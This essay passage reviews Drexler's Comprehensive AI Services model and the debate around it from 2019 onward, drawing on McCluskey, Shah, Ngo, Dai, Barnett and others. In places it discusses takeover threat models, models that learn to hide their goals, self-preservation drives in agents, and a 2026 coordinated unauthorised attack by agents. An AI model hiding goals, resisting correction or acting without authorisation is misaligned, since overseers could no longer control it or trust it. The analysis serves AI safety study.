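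Frontier AI does require expensive hardware, and large institutions lead it. McCluskey had thought this might make him confident that they would be cautious, but that looks too hopeful. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents that can pursue goals across almost every task people perform. High costs may add to the pressure to build such agents. Anthropic told investors that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations, and its revenue depends mainly on how much customers use its products. A company in that position has good reason to sell systems that customers will leave running for a long time.

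A lone hacker can now skip training a model by downloading an open-weight one, whose developer has published its trained parameters. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading private models. The user pays only to run the model, which is the cost Drexler's brain comparison was about.

McCluskey had hoped that human-level AI would need too many components for a small organisation to manage. He also expected companies to restrict access to services capable of strategic planning, and he saw little danger in someone combining a self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover. But a downloaded general model already contains many abilities, and its developer can no longer restrict access to it. By 2022 McCluskey mostly agreed with a LessWrong commenter that intelligence is the hard part and that adding agency is easy, more like writing a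 prompt.

### Has the fire alarm sounded?

McCluskey wrote that if developers need to switch to broad utility functions to compete, then AI risks are high and something is wrong with CAIS. He thought this could serve as a fire alarm, a clear sign that would make experts agree that danger is near.

Someone who thinks it has sounded can point to the shift that Bengio and colleagues described and to how much work agents now do alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, rated models by the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long human testers took. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that the update, which added much longer tasks, found some abilities still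 growing exponentially.

The opposite reading is also possible. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credited Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services rather than as one inscrutable, independent agent. Drexler counted stable, task-focused agents among his services, so an agent that spends a day rewriting one program to a specification and within a budget, and then stops, fits his model well.

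The task lengths cannot settle the matter, because they measure how long a person would take, not how broad the goal is. For example, translating a long novel is a narrow task even though it might take someone six months, while raising a share price by Friday is a broad one despite the short deadline.

METR's results on judgement are more relevant. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That suggests people still have good reason to choose the direction of research themselves. But this will keep people in charge only as long as models have these limitations.

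Going by McCluskey's exact wording, his warning sign has not appeared. Developers have given agents longer tasks and more freedom, but nobody has shown that developers *need* to give them broad utility functions to compete. Showing this would require evidence that companies tried to stay with bounded tasks and lost customers as a result. Because goals can broaden in small steps, there may never be a clear moment when the warning sign appears.

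McCluskey's *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* (2021) defines an alarm differently, as roughly something that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on AI alignment. This definition depends on what researchers say rather than on what developers build, as the 2019 one did, so either kind of alarm could occur without the other.

In one of McCluskey's scenarios, a company budgets about $100 billion for computing in a single year. He gave this a 20% chance of producing a valid alarm and a 10% chance of producing a false one. Anthropic expects to incur about $448 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. In *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), McCluskey wrote that the world seemed "approximately on track for increasing fire alarms" of the strength needed to scare governments into an agreement, though he had little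 confidence in this prediction. He now seemed to expect a series of increasingly strong alarms.

In 2019 he also called for a consortium of AI companies to promote safety guidelines and spread a shared view of how to keep AI systems' goals narrow enough. The closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its founding aims included identifying good safety practices but not setting a common limit on how broad a system's goals may be, and all four founders now sell agents.

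Such a limit would be awkward to publicise. McCluskey advised safety researchers not to suggest that anyone knows whether recursive self-improvement would be more powerful than other kinds of recursive improvement, because calling it much more powerful might tempt developers to try it. He also did not want to make them complacent about its dangers. A consortium that warned its members against broad goals would face the same difficulty, since the warning might encourage less careful companies to try them.

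### What the 50% measures

McCluskey ended his review by saying he was "around 50% confident" that CAIS, plus a normal degree of vigilance by AI developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. He was estimating whether these precautions would be sufficient, so the figure doesn't imply a 50% chance of catastrophe.

The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Let $C$ stand for the case in which developers follow CAIS with at least normal vigilance. The overall risk is then

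$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(C)\,P(\text{catastrophe} \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{not } C)$$

Suppose McCluskey's 50% is right, so that CAIS and normal vigilance would be enough in half of the cases where developers follow them. Extra effort or luck might still prevent a catastrophe in the other half. An optimist might think that developers are 90% likely to follow CAIS, that extra effort or luck would prevent a catastrophe in 80% of the cases where CAIS falls short, and that the risk without CAIS is 40%. The overall risk would then be 13%. A pessimist who put those three figures at 30%, 20% and 80% would get 68%.

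He did not define normal vigilance or say how bad a global catastrophe would have to be. It is also unclear whether the 50% allows for the chance that services turn out too slow to compete. If it does, a reader who is confident that services can keep up with agents should put the figure higher.

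## How did other readers judge the services model, then and since?

The debate had been going for three weeks when McCluskey published his review. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, posted a summary of Drexler's report on LessWrong on 8 January 2019, and much of the early discussion took place in the comments. Shah later said he had read the report three or four times because he had so much trouble understanding it.

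Like Drexler, Shah expected services to arrive before any AGI agent, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he thought that once someone could build a single integrated agent, it would outperform services at most tasks. In computer vision and then in language, networks trained end to end had beaten systems that people had divided into parts, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. McCluskey was less sure that integrated agents would outperform services.

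After exchanging emails with Drexler, Shah separated two questions. They disagreed about whether advanced systems would be modular and readable or opaque and integrated. They may have been closer on whether an opaque, integrated system would have long-term goals. Shah thought it might well not, since developers would still train it for particular bounded tasks, though he worried that training could produce an unintended goal-seeking process inside the system. Part of Drexler's model might therefore hold even if end-to-end training becomes the norm. People would lose the readable connections between components, but the systems' goals might still be bounded.

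### Do complex tasks come apart?

Richard Ngo (2019), an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, posted *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* on 12 January. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo used the post he was writing as an example. To write it, he needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would divide up that understanding, or how one service that had all of it would work with another that wrote the post.

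Ngo accepted that a future AGI might well have modules, but he doubted that people could specify the modules' jobs, or even understand them, without making the system much less competitive. Drexler's model requires each service to perform a known task. Otherwise, Ngo pointed out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination could still be unsafe in all the usual ways.

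The services also need a coordinator to assign their work and combine the results. It would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to run for as long as the plan it manages. A three-minute limit suits a program choosing a chess move, but not one supervising the construction of a power station. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such a system could compete.

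Ngo had drawn the comparison with nanotechnology eighteen days before McCluskey's review, and both men worried about a similar outcome. Ngo imagined a company that no longer needs its chief executive because AI is better at both giving advice and carrying it out. The company then tells the combined system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

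McCluskey and Ngo drew different lessons for research. McCluskey wanted companies to agree on how to keep goals narrow. Ngo thought technical researchers should still concentrate on agents with unbounded goals, since he considered those more likely to cause a catastrophe. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. He was less confident of this than of his other claims, and the argument fails if the smaller risk is much easier to work on.

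The economist Robin Hanson was more sympathetic to Drexler. His post *How Lumpy AI Services?*, which the EA Forum dates to 14 February, is about whether AI abilities would arrive in many small pieces or a few big lumps. Hanson expected small pieces, and gave economic reasons to think AI systems would benefit from modularity.

A commenter on Shah's summary proposed a compromise in which text classifiers, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator could all draw on one language model and send their errors back to improve it. Each would still have its own job, but developers would train much of the system end to end. Shah broadly agreed, but warned that people would find the shared representation harder to read as the services became more integrated. The proposal is quite close to what developers later did with foundation models.

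### Would the defenders have time to prepare?

McCluskey credited CAIS with reducing the risk that the first AGI conquers the world, but he didn't examine the defences that were supposed to achieve this. Using AI services for security is one of the main safety proposals in Drexler's report. In Section 32, Drexler argued that very powerful services could come before AGI agents, that people could use the interval for "unopposed preparation", and that the resulting defences could constrain a dangerous agent.

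In the comments on Shah's post, Wei Dai asked why there would be an interval between AI services and AGI, since somebody could combine the services into an AGI, or use them to design one, as soon as they existed. Shah suspected Drexler would answer that such an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it, though Shah expected unified agents to work better. Dai replied that if Drexler believed this, he had no need to discuss special defences against AGI, because ordinary policing and military defence would be enough.

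Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected a delay because he thought an AGI agent would need conceptual breakthroughs that services would not. Dai couldn't see why an agent would need them, since someone could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and connect that to the internet. Shah replied that this wasn't what Drexler meant by an AGI agent, since nobody would have trained the combined system towards one goal and people could inspect its plans. But Dai was imagining a hurried builder who would remove whatever made the plans readable to people. Shah conceded that the point was important and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to persuade everyone.

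McCluskey wrote in the thread that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give safely to software. After rereading the report, he decided that Drexler probably meant senior decision-makers to have a planning service that could handle dangerously broad goals, and to restrict others' access to it. That answers Dai's objection only if the restrictions hold. The objection has held up well. By 2022 McCluskey himself had come to think that adding agency was easy, and a year later Drexler acknowledged that general agentic systems might be more directly accessible than people had previously thought.

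Dai also complained that the report spent only three short paragraphs on what he called "human safety problems". These include deliberate misuse, but also the risk that AI could put well-meaning people in situations their judgement can't handle. Shah thought developers could build services to warn about disruptive technologies and human blind spots. Dai replied that these warnings might require very general reasoning, so they could arrive after simpler services had created the dangers. Shah agreed that this was a real possibility.

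A commenter on McCluskey's post disputed another of Drexler's arguments. Drexler had said in a talk that powerful actors would hesitate to try to take over the world because this would involve overthrowing the Chinese government, which would fight back. The commenter replied that deterrence requires rough equality. If the United States made a breakthrough in neural network hardware and classified it, other countries couldn't run the resulting services even if the software leaked. The commenter added that even among equals, the services might advise every government that whoever moved first was certain to win.

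Restricting the most powerful services to a few people would make an attack less likely, but the commenter feared it would leave everyone else under rulers they could never remove. McCluskey had recommended restricting access to the riskier services but had not discussed who would control the people who still had access.

### A popular review and some scores

Scott Alexander (2019) brought the report to a wider audience in August with *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He compared AI services to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but people built cars, cranes and guns as separate machines. He thought they might also build separate systems for different intellectual tasks.

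Alexander found this almost obvious, and it worried him that he hadn't thought of it when he read *Superintelligence*. But he had doubts about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, which seem to need something like common sense. If developers produced that by training systems in simulated worlds, much as evolution produced people, the systems might acquire drives. He also wondered whether AI could keep improving without choosing for itself what to look at or read next, as people and animals do.

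Like McCluskey, he suspected that agents would be more effective than services, and he expected this to create pressure to build agents. He didn't understand why Drexler disagreed, and he reached no firm conclusion. Unlike McCluskey, he misread the report on an important point. He thought that automating every part of AI research would be "a weird idiosyncratic project" that nobody would choose first, but automated research was central to Drexler's model.

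LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* page includes scores and comment counts for the five responses below. On 20 June 2026 they stood as follows.

| Post on LessWrong | Date in 2019 | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's summary | 8 January | 123 | 77 |
| Ngo's comments | 12 January | 73 | 14 |
| McCluskey's review | 1 February | 35 | 10 |
| Link to Hanson's post | 17 February | 15 | 2 |
| Link to Alexander's review | 28 August | 46 | 9 |

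Shah's post drew more than two-thirds of the comments on LessWrong. It came first, and Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, gave it extra prominence. The counts also leave out discussion elsewhere, including 254 comments on Alexander's own blog. They show how much attention each post got on LessWrong but are weak evidence of whose arguments were better. Habryka later wrote that Drexler had made concrete the intuitions many people relied on, but that those intuitions weren't very good for modelling AGI.

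### One model for many tasks

In June 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett raised a new objection. He still agreed with much of the report but thought it had missed foundation models. He had taken it to mean, perhaps not as Drexler intended, that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Automation would then spread slowly through the economy, starting with the cheapest tasks.

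Barnett showed the difference with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task separately. Now suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and that adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. In billions of dollars, automating $n$ tasks costs

$$C_{\text{separate}} = 1000n \qquad \text{versus} \qquad C_{\text{shared}} = 999 + n$$

The first task costs $1 trillion either way. A hundred tasks cost $100 trillion separately, but only about $1.1 trillion with the shared model. Companies could therefore go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything, which is the kind of large lump Hanson had not expected. Barnett added that real models gradually become more general, so the change might be less abrupt than in his example.

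The high fixed cost also limits the supply of the best models to a few companies, and the spending described earlier supports this. Barnett still expected some specialisation, because a small model adapted to one job is cheaper to run. But he expected most of the important systems to descend from a handful of original models, so a flaw in one of those could spread through the whole economy. He thought that a few developers would be easier to control, which might roughly offset this danger.

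A commenter on Barnett's post thought it was too kind to Drexler. The commenter preferred a 2017 Facebook comment by Yudkowsky about an opaque system in a single laboratory, whose developers patch one kind of misbehaviour after another until the system learns to hide its goals. The commenter thought the world of 2023 looked more like one big agent than an economy of separate services, because it had a few large models and every copy of each had the same memories and much the same values.

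Barnett replied that people already expected opaque models in 2017, and that nobody had shown a real training run producing a model that secretly plots. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was a bounded service, and its copies weren't working together towards any long-term goal. The commenter answered that the copies would act as a single entity if they ever started plotting. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face in 2026 gives some support to the commenter's view, since many agents worked together without authorisation. But agents can cooperate on one operation without sharing the lasting goal that Yudkowsky's scenario requires.

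### Drexler's reappraisal and his critics

Drexler reviewed his report a few weeks after Barnett's post. He wrote that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", even though large language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Now a single technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it to each role with further training or just a written prompt. He concluded that general abilities make specialisation easier.

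He conceded more about agents. One of his arguments had been that an AGI agent is more complex than a set of services because it must combine many different functions in one system. He now thought language models had weakened this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also warned that models able to imitate all sorts of people could readily act out the worst kinds of agent. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable than services, but he thought people would probably build them.

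This defence works if Drexler's claim was about how people organise AI, because one general model can fill many bounded roles, just as one person can hold different jobs. The defence works less well for his safety arguments, several of which depended on components that differ from each other and lack abilities they don't need. Drexler answered that developers can diversify models through training and prompts, but a prompt changes a model's role without removing anything it has learned.

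A reader on LessWrong argued that Drexler had overlooked a reason to want an agent. Services may cover everything the productive economy needs, but someone who simply wants more money would pay a great deal for an agent that earns it by any means, with almost no supervision. Another reader argued that a group of services takes longer to observe, decide and act than a single agent, so people would need aligned agents to guard against hostile ones.

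In a later essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler argued that people expect intelligence to come with basic drives because every intelligence they have known evolved, and organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. But developers select AI systems for how well they perform tasks, he wrote, so self-preservation is optional. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone creates a will to survive. The argument is weaker for agents trained on long tasks, because staying in operation can help an agent finish, and training can spread traits that merely accompany success.

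Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in his 2026 guide to reading Drexler that the recent essays show what people could build, and are neither straight predictions nor quite prescriptions. He also listed questions that Drexler says little about, including when people would want agents anyway, how far very large models will concentrate economic power, and how a world full of capable services might go badly wrong. McCluskey had raised the first question in 2019, and Barnett had raised the second in 2023.

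One critic asked why anyone should listen to Drexler. In 1995 he had predicted that by 2026 the world would have complete molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and much of its economy outside the solar system. A later comparison ranked him last of seven futurists. Cotton-Barratt replied that he valued Drexler's reasoning about possible technologies more than his dates. Another reader pointed out that in 1986 Drexler had correctly expected a global hypertext system within a decade. The bad forecasts are a reason to distrust his timetables, but they are weaker evidence against CAIS, which gives an order of events but no dates.

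### McCluskey's later views

McCluskey (2022) returned to the services model in *QNR Prospects*, his review of another nearly book-length work by Drexler. QNRs, or "quasilinguistic neural representations", attach a learned numerical representation of meaning to each word or phrase and link these representations in grammar-like structures. Many services could build on one shared store of this knowledge without relearning the basics. McCluskey thought this could keep CAIS competitive as AI passed human level.

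He also expected the store to be easier to inspect. He guessed that the difficulty of finding a particular belief in one enormous network grows roughly in proportion to the amount of knowledge it holds. In Drexler's design, the difficulty of understanding one concept might grow at worst with the logarithm of the number of concepts. On those guesses, going from a million concepts to a billion would make the search in the single network a thousand times harder, but would make a concept in Drexler's design at most 50% harder to understand.

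The review also clarified the old argument about modularity. McCluskey had come to think that the serious disagreement was over whether machines would invent modules that people can't understand or people would help define them. Ngo had made much the same distinction in 2019. McCluskey leaned towards the human-guided kind, partly because he thought Hanson's economic reasons were decent and partly because he expected its benefits to grow as systems became more complex. Drexler thought natural language already contains good boundaries, since people have spent centuries deciding which concepts deserve a word.

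McCluskey didn't expect developers to reach human-level generality just by scaling up GPT-3 with a plausible amount of computing power. He also wrote that "foundation models" was too unclear a concept to be of much value, a year before Barnett centred his objection on it. Developers have since got much further with large general models than McCluskey's comments would suggest, though they have also added a lot of other training. McCluskey also saw a danger in Drexler's proposal, because a shared store of knowledge would help agents learn faster if anyone built them.

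In September 2025, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, McCluskey still recommended CAIS for hints about how to separate the ability to predict what will happen from the ability to steer events towards a goal. He hoped regulators could restrict research that makes AI more agent-like while letting prediction improve, and he wanted to use superhuman predictions to judge which safety strategies would work. He also wanted to prepare for a possible shutdown of AI development around 2027, when he thought there was about a 30% chance that one would be politically feasible.

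McCluskey (2025) went into more technical detail in *IABIED*, a follow-up named after the book's initials. He was "maybe 75% confident" that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely. He saw a better than 50% chance that a fire alarm would significantly alter AI policy, but would have said about 5% if he had thought AI would improve as suddenly as Yudkowsky once expected. He was 60% confident that the path to safety involves a focus on corrigibility. His 2019 estimate was about whether CAIS and normal vigilance would be enough, which is a different question, so he did not revise it with these figures.

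The follow-up also discussed the subject he had passed over in 2019. He now expected people to build defences with AI smarter than any single human, and thought it would be a close call whether those defences improved fast enough.

McCluskey's interest in corrigibility had been growing for some time. In December 2024 he published a post called *Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal* (Bayesian Investor Blog archive, 2026). In the services model, corrigibility is mostly a by-product of the way people use software, but McCluskey now wanted developers to make it the goal of the AI itself.

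McCluskey (2026) argued in *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* that a corrigible AI would learn more and more about what the person in charge wants, until it could act on those wishes without instructions. He thought it would eventually be almost indistinguishable from an AI that shared the person's values. Such an AI would be very different from software that waits for a command and then returns to its prior state.

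Max Harms, whose concept of corrigibility McCluskey was using, had given perhaps a 25% chance that people might need a corrigible AGI working at speeds and complexities beyond what a team of wise operators can verify. McCluskey was less troubled by complexity, since someone who trusts a mechanic's honesty can take his advice without following his reasoning, but he found speed harder. He hoped, without giving a probability, that corrigible systems would help arrange a worldwide agreement to slow down before competition forced decisions that nobody had time to check.
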